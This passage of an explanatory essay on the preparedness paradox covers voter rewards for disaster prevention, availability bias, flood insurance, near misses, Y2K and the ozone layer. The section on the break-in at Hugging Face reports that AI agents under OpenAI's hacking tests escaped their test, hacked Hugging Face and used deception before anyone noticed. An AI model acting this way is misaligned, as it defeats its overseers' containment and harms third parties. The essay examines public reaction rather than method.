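The result about private benefits is the most informative. Grants to clear debris are also relief but earned no detectable reward, so it is more accurate to say that voters reward cheques than that they reward relief. They may do so out of self-interest, or because a cheque is the one kind of disaster spending that its recipient is certain to notice. Preparedness grants to individuals, such as money to strengthen a roof, could help separate these explanations, but only 0.4% of preparedness spending took that form, which is too little to tell.

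Voters can't see what would have happened without prevention, which is the preparedness paradox again. Relief doesn't have this problem, because a family that gets a $5,000 payment knows it would otherwise have had $5,000 less.

One of Healy and Malhotra's calculations comes close to testing this explanation. They found that earlier preparedness spending earned the president's party no more votes in counties that then suffered more damage, where people might have seen its value, than in counties that suffered less. But the recorded damage is the damage that preparedness failed to prevent, and a president from the other party had often replaced the one who paid for the work. The result is therefore little evidence of how people vote when their levee has worked.

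### What people say when asked

Election results show what voters rewarded, which may differ from what they want. To study voters' preferences directly, the political scientists Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in autumn 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. Neither sample was random, but quotas and weights made both resemble the adult population.

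The survey explained the difference between prevention and relief, and reminded people that spending much more might require a tax increase. When asked which the government should prioritize, 69% of respondents chose prevention, 20% chose relief and 11% gave another answer. Clear majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in the government also chose prevention. When asked about each kind of spending separately, 29% wanted to spend "much more" on prevention and 22% on relief.

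Respondents thought of prevention on their own nearly as often as relief. When asked what came to mind about disaster spending, before the survey had mentioned either one, about 30% brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief.

COVID-19 might have made people unusually keen on prevention in 2021. By 2023, the share who put prevention first had fallen by about five points. The prevention cycle would predict a fall, but this one was small, and a large majority still favoured prevention.

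Gilens and colleagues then tested whether this preference would affect votes. Respondents rated how likely they were to vote for each of four hypothetical governors running for re-election. One had increased spending on prevention and one had not. The other two differed in the same way on relief. The governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Increasing spending on prevention raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. On the full scale of answers, the gain from prevention was 3.3 times the gain from relief.

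This result is the opposite of what happened in the county data, and there are several reasons to discount it. The taxes were imaginary. The governor had no party or opponent, and respondents knew almost nothing about the governor beyond this one decision. They had also just rated nine arguments for prevention and ten for relief, including one that a dollar of prevention saves $15. Few voters have such arguments fresh in mind when they vote.

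The survey also doesn't measure how voters judge prevention after years without a disaster. Respondents immediately judge a governor who has prepared for a disaster that hasn't happened yet. They might feel differently after paying the tax for ten calm years.

To check that people meant what they said, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures about preventing natural disasters. They found 12 between 1990 and 2022, 11 of them referendums that legislatures had put on general-election ballots. Voters approved nine of the 11, or 82%, compared with 75% of all such referendums. If one more had failed, the figure would have been 73%, so this shows only that prevention is about as popular as the other things legislatures ask voters to approve.

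In 2006, California's voters approved about $4 billion of borrowing for flood control, with 64% in favour. A poll two weeks earlier had found about 60% support among those who had made up their minds. The measure also won 67% in Los Angeles County, which would get little of the money. However, the vote came the year after Hurricane Katrina, and supporters used it as their main argument in the official ballot guide. Voters also had a description of the project in front of them, and no politician's career depended on the result.

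In other surveys, too, people didn't strongly prefer relief. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (2021), Bechtel and Mannino asked Americans to divide a disaster budget, and the typical respondent gave 48% to preparedness. *Prevention or relief?* (2026), by researchers at Stony Brook University, describes an experiment in which Americans read about either a prevention policy or a relief policy for a fictional town facing a flood. The town's residents were either cooperative or uncooperative with the government. Overall, participants did not support relief more than prevention, and when the residents were uncooperative, participants supported prevention more than relief.

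*Prevention or Relief?*, a student poster by Kim from the same university, describes what seems to be an earlier version with 397 participants. The uncooperative residents vowed to defy any evacuation order. The prevention policy was an $80 million drainage canal that would cost each taxpayer about $100. Without it, the flood would do at least $100 million in damage.

Participants knew that the flood was coming and what it would cost, so they didn't have to imagine what would happen without prevention. Nobody has that certainty in real life. The poster concludes that voters can be persuaded to support prevention if someone spells out the outcomes. The experiment is good evidence that people have no built-in dislike of prevention, but it can't show how they would treat a politician who had built the canal if the river then stayed low.

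### What legislators think voters want

Politicians may believe that voters care mainly about disaster relief. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators were open to spending more on preparedness, but said they heeded attentive voters less on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on the study, legislators typically assume that the public cares more about relief and that relief will help them get re-elected.

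Legislators' first assumption, about what constituents want, looks wrong. Their second, about what constituents reward, may well be right, at least for relief given as direct payments.

Short goes further in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, saying that officials are wrong to assume that voters won't reward prevention or may punish it. The evidence mostly supports him on punishment, since the election results show no clear loss of votes from preparedness. His claim about reward relies on a survey that told every respondent what the governor had done. Short does add the important condition that officials need to explain to voters why the spending is necessary.

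### How both findings can be true

Voters can reward a politician for prevention only if they know about it. Survey respondents learned about it from the survey, while voters in the county data had to find out for themselves.

The effect of prevention on votes could depend heavily on how many voters hear about it. Suppose voters would react as they did in the survey, where prevention raised firm support by 9.9 points. If one voter in a hundred hears about a project, the gain across the whole electorate is about 0.1 points, which Healy and Malhotra could not have distinguished from zero. The gain rises to about five points if half of voters hear about it, which they would have seen clearly in the county data.

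The comparison is rough because the survey was about governors and gave no sums of money. But ignorance alone would explain the results only if just one voter in a hundred knew about a project, so it probably isn't the full explanation. More likely, somewhat more people know, and prevention affects real votes much less than it affects survey answers. A survey about disasters makes them seem more important than they are on election day, when somebody who sincerely wants better levees can still choose a president because of the economy.

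Voters' ignorance of prevention may also sustain itself. Gilens and colleagues suggest that officials who think nobody cares about prevention may not bother to publicize it. Voters then don't hear about it and don't reward it, which seems to prove the officials right. News coverage does little to break this cycle because it tends to focus on the damage a disaster is currently doing.

None of these studies measured news coverage and votes together, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment in which some local officials learned that a newspaper had covered a flood caused by failing infrastructure. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a large tax increase. Airport security also fits this explanation, because every passenger sees it and Healy and Malhotra mention that governments may even spend too much on it.

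The closest thing to a real test was Project Impact, which FEMA started in the late 1990s. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders, which made it much more widely known than usual. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote held up 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because FEMA chose the communities and they may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, the same day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. Project Impact got some of the credit for limiting the damage there.

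## How closely does public judgement of a risk follow its visible failures?

People worry more about a danger after a failure and less after a long calm, as we would expect if they judge it by what they notice. Everyone in New Orleans noticed Hurricane Katrina, but someone can live behind a levee for years without knowing who paid for it. The link between failures and worry is fairly loose, though. Flood insurance purchases rise by only about 9% after a flood. A near miss can make people more or less careful, depending on how they understand it. When AI agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, people who heard a clear account of it were alarmed, but national polls hardly changed.

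### Judging a risk by what comes to mind

The availability bias is one possible reason why disaster budgets shrink. It comes from judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a rule of thumb that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the *availability heuristic* in *Availability* (1973). The rule usually works, because common things tend to come to mind more easily, but it fails when examples are easy to remember for some other reason.

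In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some heard 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. Other participants were asked to write down every name they could remember, and they recalled about 12 of the 19 famous names and about 8 of the 20 others.

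Plane crashes come to mind readily because they are vivid and widely reported, which gives the risk of flying high *salience*. A crash that a mechanic prevented by replacing a cracked part has no salience.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues looked for the same kind of error in judgements of real dangers. They asked students and members of the League of Women Voters about 41 causes of death in the United States. Some participants said which of two causes killed more people. Others estimated the number of deaths from each cause, after learning the true figure for one as a reference point.

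Participants ranked causes of death roughly correctly, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. People who are unsure of a number tend to guess too close to the middle, so this pattern alone is not evidence for the availability heuristic. The mistakes about particular causes are stronger evidence. Participants thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. They also thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed roughly 15 times as many.

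In *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic (1979) counted the deaths reported in two local newspapers, one in Massachusetts and one in Oregon. Both papers ran far more articles about fatal accidents than about fatal diseases, and both covered murder heavily. The causes that got the most coverage relative to the number of deaths they caused were generally the ones whose frequency people overestimated.

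This doesn't prove that newspapers caused the mistakes. Editors may print stories about murders and tornadoes because readers already find them frightening. People also learn about risks outside the news. Thorsten Pachur and colleagues (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, found that the deaths people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their judgements well. Someone whose uncle died of asthma probably won't rank tornadoes as a greater risk, whatever the newspapers print.

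Availability makes the preparedness paradox harder to avoid. A resident may know that a levee works and still feel safe without it after thirty dry years, because no flood comes to mind. The evidence that corrected Ben's estimate of the hazard in the earlier example might not be enough for this resident.

### What people do after a flood

Insurance purchases are useful evidence alongside surveys because buyers are spending their own money. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), Justin Gallagher tracked flood insurance in thousands of American communities. Most of it comes from a federal programme, so he could count the policies in each community every year and see how the number changed after a large regional flood.

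In the year after a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person rose by about 9%. The increase then faded steadily and was gone after about nine years. It was also smaller than it sounds. In a town where 100 households had flood insurance, about nine more would buy it, and the other households would remain uninsured.

Gallagher also looked at communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, so their residents would have seen much of the same local news. Purchases there rose by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. This is some of the best evidence that people act on failures they have only heard about. But towns that share television stations are usually close together, and some residents may have watched their own river rise or helped a relative clean up.

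Federal disaster aid also helps explain why insurance purchases rose in flooded towns, because homeowners who accept certain kinds of aid have to buy flood insurance. In *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, Carolyn Kousky (2017) found that purchases on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts rose by about 7% after a hurricane and that the effect had disappeared within three years. She argues that the aid rule helps explain such rises. But people in dry towns received no such aid, so the rule can't explain why they bought insurance.

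Purchases would also decline if people lowered their estimate of the risk after quiet years, as the town in the earlier example does. Gallagher's data help show whether people do this well. Suppose a town has had two floods in 50 years, so residents put the risk at 4% a year, and then it floods again. Someone who counts every year equally would now estimate the risk at 5.9%, based on three floods in 51 years. It would take another 24 quiet years for this estimate to return to 4%.

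Now suppose residents give each year only 80% as much weight as the year after it. The latest year then has a fifth of the total weight, so the new flood adds about 20 percentage points to their estimate. After ten quiet years, it adds only about two. These numbers are invented, but Gallagher found that purchases rose suddenly and that the rise vanished within a decade, which looks more like the second case. He concluded that people either forget past floods or never knew about them.

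Those two possibilities call for different remedies. A family that moved to the town last year may not know about the flood, and might learn of it from a high-water mark painted on the town hall. The mark would do less for a neighbour who remembers the flood but no longer worries about it.

### Why some near misses reassure people

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. People often treat a near miss as a success rather than a warning, even though it reveals the danger without anyone getting hurt.

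Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to rate the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission failed in one, succeeded in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. People's ratings of the lucky manager were much closer to their ratings of the successful one than to their ratings of the one whose mission failed.

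NASA had made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. Pieces of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle on many flights. Each time it landed safely, and managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

Some near misses alarm people and others don't. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin tested why in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012). In one experiment, participants imagined a hurricane approaching their house and had to decide whether to leave. Some read that earlier storms had done no damage. Others read that the house was undamaged but a tree had fallen on a neighbour's car.

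People who read only that earlier storms had done no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about earlier storms. The detail about the tree countered this effect. The researchers call a near miss *resilient* when people see it as a disaster that did not occur, and *vulnerable* when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. They found the same pattern in decisions about Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

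Tinsley and colleagues regard the reassured participants as mistaken, because surviving earlier storms by chance does not make the next one safer. That is mostly right. If each storm has a 10% chance of wrecking a house, the house will survive three in a row 73% of the time, so its survival is only weak evidence that it is strong. Still, a homeowner might reasonably take it as some evidence that the house is sturdier than average. People have a much better reason to feel reassured if a safeguard, such as storm shutters, prevented the harm.

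The participants were also imagining storms, whereas people who live through a real one find out about the neighbour's car without reading about it. The experiments are better evidence that the description of a near miss matters than of how much it matters. That gives whoever describes it some influence. After an accident at a chemical plant, the company can say truthfully that its valves contained the leak, and the union can say truthfully that the wind was blowing away from the school. (Some industries have formal systems for reporting near misses, partly so that workers don't have to decide alone which ones are important.)

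### The break-in at Hugging Face

In debates on AI, a *warning shot* is a limited but alarming failure that could prompt action before a worse one. The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest recent candidate. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that the agents escaped the controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face's systems, and that neither company knew at first.

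By chance, the consulting firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk at the time. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. Each round had separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences they like or dislike.

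In July, the script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, were worried about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. After more facts about the break-in came out, Engagious replaced this argument with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test, hacked others and used deception.

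The new script was much more persuasive. People in the July groups had seen catastrophic risk as conjecture, but those in August took it seriously, and many were horrified. Most had never heard of the break-in. They also brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*, roughly as the availability heuristic would predict. With no real catastrophe to remember, people could draw only on fiction, and the break-in gave them a real event.

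This is weak as an experiment, though, because Engagious changed other parts of the script as well. The August version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which could have made sceptics more receptive by itself. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The two rounds took place weeks apart, and Engagious reports neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. To isolate the effect of the break-in, Engagious would have needed to randomly assign people to scripts that were otherwise the same.

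The tests also measured immediate reactions, and someone who was horrified at the time may have stopped thinking about it a few days later. The survey on disaster prevention had a similar limitation because people judged governors right after reading arguments for prevention.

In the July round, participants supported all six proposed policies, such as making companies report worrying incidents, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Their other complaints about AI, such as its effects on jobs and children, were apparently enough reason to support them. The break-in therefore seems to have changed what people believed about the danger more than which policies they wanted.

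### What the national polls show

If a story this alarming had reached most of the country, concern about AI should have risen between spring and autumn. Quinnipiac University asked the same question before and after July. In its poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In a second poll with the same title, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the figure was 53% at the end of September.

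The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin for the change between them is nearly five points. A true rise of more than about three points is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one could easily have gone unnoticed. To take an invented example, if hearing about the break-in would change the answers of 15 people in 100, and one adult in five had heard a proper account, the national rise would be three points.

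The question was also a poor test, because someone may be shaken by agents breaking into a company's computers and still expect AI to be useful for homework and recipes. A question about the survival of humanity would have been better, but Quinnipiac's March release has no such question to compare with September's.

The monthly Reuters/Ipsos poll seems to show more movement, though the change may be chance. Lange reports that 39% of Americans thought in September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin for the difference is about 4.2 points (3 × √2), which is larger than the rise. Both polls also came after the July break-in, so even a real rise would be a response to something later or a delayed response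 to the break-in.

Among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was developing too fast was the same in late July as in early May, at 71%, even though the story was coming out at the time. The published figure did fall, from 71% in May (YouGov, 2026) to 63% in July, according to YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (2026). But the three answers add up to 100% in May and only 89% in July, so the July figures evidently include people who weren't sure.

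Two other surveys show the trend in opinion before most people could have heard of the break-in. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42% in February and March and 39% in June and July, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

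| Poll | Question | Before the break-in became widely known | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
| Lange, on Reuters/Ipsos | Negative effect on society | – | 36% (August), 39% (September) |
| YouGov | Developing too fast, among those with an opinion | 71% (May), 71% (late July) | – |
| Gallup | More harm than good | 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) | – |
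| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative effect on the United States | 42% (February–March), 39% (June–July) | – |

Figures in the table can be compared along a row, but comparing different rows is risky because the questions differ. Quinnipiac's figure in March was 16 points higher than Gallup's in May, largely because Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose.

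The same problem makes it hard to say how many Americans fear extinction. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac University they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a poll covered by Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In an October poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), people rated various risks and 33% said the risk of extinction was high, but a person could easily be in all three groups.

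How pollsters recruit people also affects the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that had recruited people at random, and left out polls of volunteers who sign up online. Volunteer polls can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, so its trends are safer to use than its exact percentages.

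In all five of Roser's surveys, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. Pew found in June that 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. So Americans became more negative about AI, but most of the change pollsters have measured came before July 2026.

This may be partly specific to the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of 30 countries in which 52% of people said AI products made them nervous, but 59% thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

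### Jobs, insiders and the break-in

Worry about jobs grew at about the same time as general pessimism about AI. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac University's polls, while the share who expected it to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%. Gallup found the largest increases in both worries among adults under 30. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports that young people increasingly worry about losing jobs to AI. These findings don't prove that fear for jobs caused the wider pessimism, but a break-in that happened later can't have caused it.

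Opinion can also change quickly when people can see what they are judging. Opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between two waves of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, about four months apart. Over the same period, opinion about AI's overall effect on the country didn't get significantly worse. Neighbours can see and hear a large data centre without needing an expert to explain it.

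The effect of insiders' warnings is harder to separate from that of the break-in because the warnings came soon after it. In early September a researcher at Anthropic, a main rival of OpenAI, resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. Major AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, and 69% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed that news, according to Lange. Most people in Engagious's August focus groups, however, had never heard of the break-in. The comparison is rough because focus groups don't represent the country and people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news.

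In late September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing concern. Quinnipiac's figures were flat, though it asked different questions. If concern did rise, the timing fits the warnings somewhat better than the break-in, which had happened two months earlier. The break-in may also have contributed indirectly by making insiders more willing to speak or journalists more willing to listen.

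Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, including 45% who had none. This distrust may be one reason why conservatives in the first dial tests dismissed warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. But liberals found the same warnings fairly convincing, so distrust can't be the whole explanation. People may also believe a warning from an executive they distrust because it seems to go against the company's interests. Researchers who give up their jobs to issue a warning are a separate case.

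Polls give mixed evidence on whether the break-in, which showed AI agents acting on their own, raised that fear in particular. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans in September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac University asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. The result that most suggests an effect is from an ABC News poll, in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, more than for any other risk, including job losses. This could reflect the break-in, but human criminals use AI for hacking too, and the poll gives no earlier figure for comparison.

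In April 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4 and a well-known open letter calling for a pause in AI development, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race (YouGov, 2023). YouGov (2023) found that the share was 43% that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36% by the end of 2024. No catastrophe followed, and concern faded, much as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict.

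Concern has since recovered, mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

This seems to conflict with the dial tests, in which the account of the break-in persuaded conservatives too. Perhaps few conservatives heard the story outside a focus group. Or perhaps they heard it along with a reply, since ABC News notes that President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". The focus groups did hear an optimistic script about AI, but that is milder than hearing a politician they support say the danger is made up. The polls can't separate these explanations, because the pollsters didn't ask whether people had heard of the break-in.

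Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, widely noticed event that moves an issue up the public agenda. The break-in was sudden, but probably too few people noticed it in its first weeks for it to count as one for the general public. There were no pictures of it, no one died, and, unlike Katrina, it can't be understood without several sentences explaining what an agent is.

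Even people who say they are worried about AI may rarely think about it. In a conversation published by The Argument, an American magazine, Kobe Yank-Jacobs wondered what would make the public care more about AI and feared it would take a crisis. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown for years that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

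It is too early to say whether the concern of September 2026 will last. In October, 57% of Americans told ABC News that AI was bad for society, and 64% said it was developing too fast (Associated Press, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Americans were still uneasy, but these polls can't show whether concern has risen or fallen since September, because they came from different organisations that asked their own questions. A decline as slow as the one in Gallagher's towns, where flood insurance took about nine years to return to normal, would also be hard to see after a month.

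## How were Y2K, the ozone hole and measles remembered once the danger had passed?

Y2K, the ozone hole and measles are old enough to show how people remember a danger decades later, unlike the recent break-in at Hugging Face. Just after the start of 2000, most Americans credited repairs for the lack of computer failures, but by 2024 most called Y2K an exaggerated problem. Governments have supported the ozone treaty for almost 40 years, though some commentators call that danger exaggerated too. Measles vaccination has fallen and the disease has returned to places that had got rid of it, but only partly because people have forgotten what measles was like.

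### The Y2K fault and its repair

Many early computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year to save space. In 1992, such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1888 as 92 minus 88, or 4. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a 104-year-old American woman who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because of this error. In 2000, the same arithmetic would go wrong for almost everybody. Some programs also used the year 99 to mark the end of a file, and some programmers had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year.

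The most reliable repair was to store all four digits of the year, but that was expensive because every system that exchanged dates had to change too. *Windowing* was cheaper. A repaired program kept two-digit years but might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This only postponed the fault until the end of the window, and nobody knows how many such programs are still running.

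The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K, $8.5 billion of it within the federal government, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Worldwide estimates run from about $300 billion to $500 billion, the highest from a *Newsweek* journalist. Progress on the repairs is better documented. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that the share of the main federal departments' critical systems that were ready rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999.

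Some organisations tested for the Y2K fault by setting their clocks forward. A Swedish nuclear reactor shut down, and the security system at a Chrysler factory in Michigan wouldn't let anyone in or out. The British army's Rapier missiles would not have fired at an attacking aircraft. These tests are the best evidence that the fault was real, because they show what unrepaired machines did. They are less useful for judging the harm, which depends on how long each machine would have stayed broken.

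Few serious failures occurred in 2000. A faulty Y2K repair cut the Pentagon off from satellite intelligence for two and a half hours and reduced the amount it received for several days. Systems that warn pilots of dangerous winds failed at eight American sites for about two hours, but the weather was good. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, as though a film had been kept for 100 years.

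The worst case Thomas describes was in England. A program used in nine hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The mistake was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusually high number of babies had the condition.

### Was such a large repair necessary?

The Australian economist John Quiggin had already doubted the danger of Y2K in 1999. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted, because people who did little also fared well. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. Eastern Europe and most poorer countries almost ignored the problem, as did many small businesses and schools in rich countries, yet hardly any of them had serious trouble.

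This is a strong argument, because defenders of prevention usually complain that nobody can see what would have happened without it. With Y2K, people could see, because some countries had prepared little or not at all. In a Gallup poll on December 28, 1999, 70% of Americans wrongly thought major Y2K problems were likely in other countries.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up with UN and World Bank support, replied that countries which started late had benefited from others' work. Repairing old business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, but only a few cents by the end, because programmers had written tools that automated most of the repairs. Early starters had also found out which machines were safe. In late 1998, experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into equipment to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests suggested 0.001%. Many foreign companies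 used the same software as American ones, and multinationals repaired the systems of their branches abroad.

Quiggin answers that, in that case, Australia should have copied Italy and waited. That might have worked for Australia, but if every country had waited, nobody would have written the tools or tested the chips.

Italy had also done more than Quiggin suggests. According to figures Thomas quotes, it spent $97 per telephone line in 1999 (lines being a rough measure of how many computers a country had), while the United States spent $195. But these figures leave out earlier years, when the Americans did most of their work. One firm estimated that the United States spent $34 billion in 1999 and $134 billion overall. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, the United States spent about eight times as much per line in total, so the comparison still partly supports Quiggin.

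Another reply is that many failures never became public. Surveys before 2000 found that more than 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches, but hardly anyone outside those companies had heard about them. The Senate Special Committee noticed that 32 countries, including Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the international centre even though news services had found some there. Its chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News.

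This reply helps the sceptics at least as much as the defenders. If a shop can repair its till before customers notice, it could safely have waited for the till to break. Quiggin calls this "fix on failure" and recommends it for nearly everything except vital systems that have to run continuously. For those, he too would have wanted a vigorous repair effort. Air traffic controllers, for example, can't do without radar even for a morning.

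Quiggin makes a weaker argument about 1999. Consultants had predicted that 35% of Y2K failures would happen that year, for example when companies began their 2000 financial year. No critical system reportedly failed, so he expected none to fail in 2000 even if all repairs stopped. But organisations had already repaired many critical systems by 1999, so the lack of failures that year is poor evidence about unrepaired ones.

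He is more convincing on why companies would overspend. A manager who waited would get little thanks for saving money and might lose a lawsuit if something broke, while nobody sued managers for repairing too much. Thomas, who ran Y2K services for the consulting firm Deloitte, thinks the repairs were a success but admits that suppliers exaggerated the threat. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew contained no clock.

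So governments and companies were right to repair vital systems in advance, but much of the other work could probably have waited, though it is hard to say how much. Leon Kappelman, a professor who had worked on the problem, told Slate that 80–90% of the money was well spent, but that is a guess. Australia's official report on a programme that cost an estimated A$12 billion was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. The Senate committee judged the American spending necessary, largely on the basis of testimony and research from before 2000.

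### How opinion of Y2K changed

Most Americans still believed the Y2K danger had been real just after it passed, though the preparedness paradox might lead us to expect otherwise. In a CBS News telephone poll of 707 Americans on January 2, 2000, 63% said there were few problems because of the time and effort spent on repairs, while 32% said the problems had never been serious.

In January 2024, YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over to choose between two descriptions of Y2K. Most (68%) picked "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources", 14% picked a serious problem that was effectively managed, and 18% weren't sure. Among people who remembered being worried at the time, 25% picked the second description, compared with 9% of the rest.

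The polls aren't directly comparable. YouGov's first option combined two criticisms, so people who thought the danger was real but the spending excessive may have chosen it. Its respondents came from a volunteer panel, and the youngest were about five in 1999. But these differences probably don't fully explain the 49-point fall in the share who credited the work.

The Senate's Y2K committee disbanded on February 29, 2000, the international centre was due to close the next day, and the president's Y2K council closed at the end of March, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). Closing them was reasonable because they had finished their job, but it left no official body to defend the repairs by recording failures or estimating what the repairs had prevented. Uenuma (2019), in *20 Years Later, the Y2K bug seems like a joke*, describes how Y2K became a punch line once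 the relief of the first days had passed. Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, finds that hardly anyone involved in the argument over the repairs has changed their mind, and that almost no serious research was done that could have settled it.

That doesn't prove a permanent Y2K office would have preserved the credit. People had also seen Italy do fine, and some may have changed their minds for Quiggin's reasons.

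### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise high enough to destroy this ozone. This was mostly a prediction until 1985, when Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units, the usual measure, to about 200. Scientists now call the area where ozone is below 220 units the ozone hole (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*).

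The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments turned the cuts into a ban. Countries have now phased out 99% of the chemicals it controls, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. The treaty requires its members to review the science at least every four years, so the reviews continue whether or not the ozone layer is in the news.

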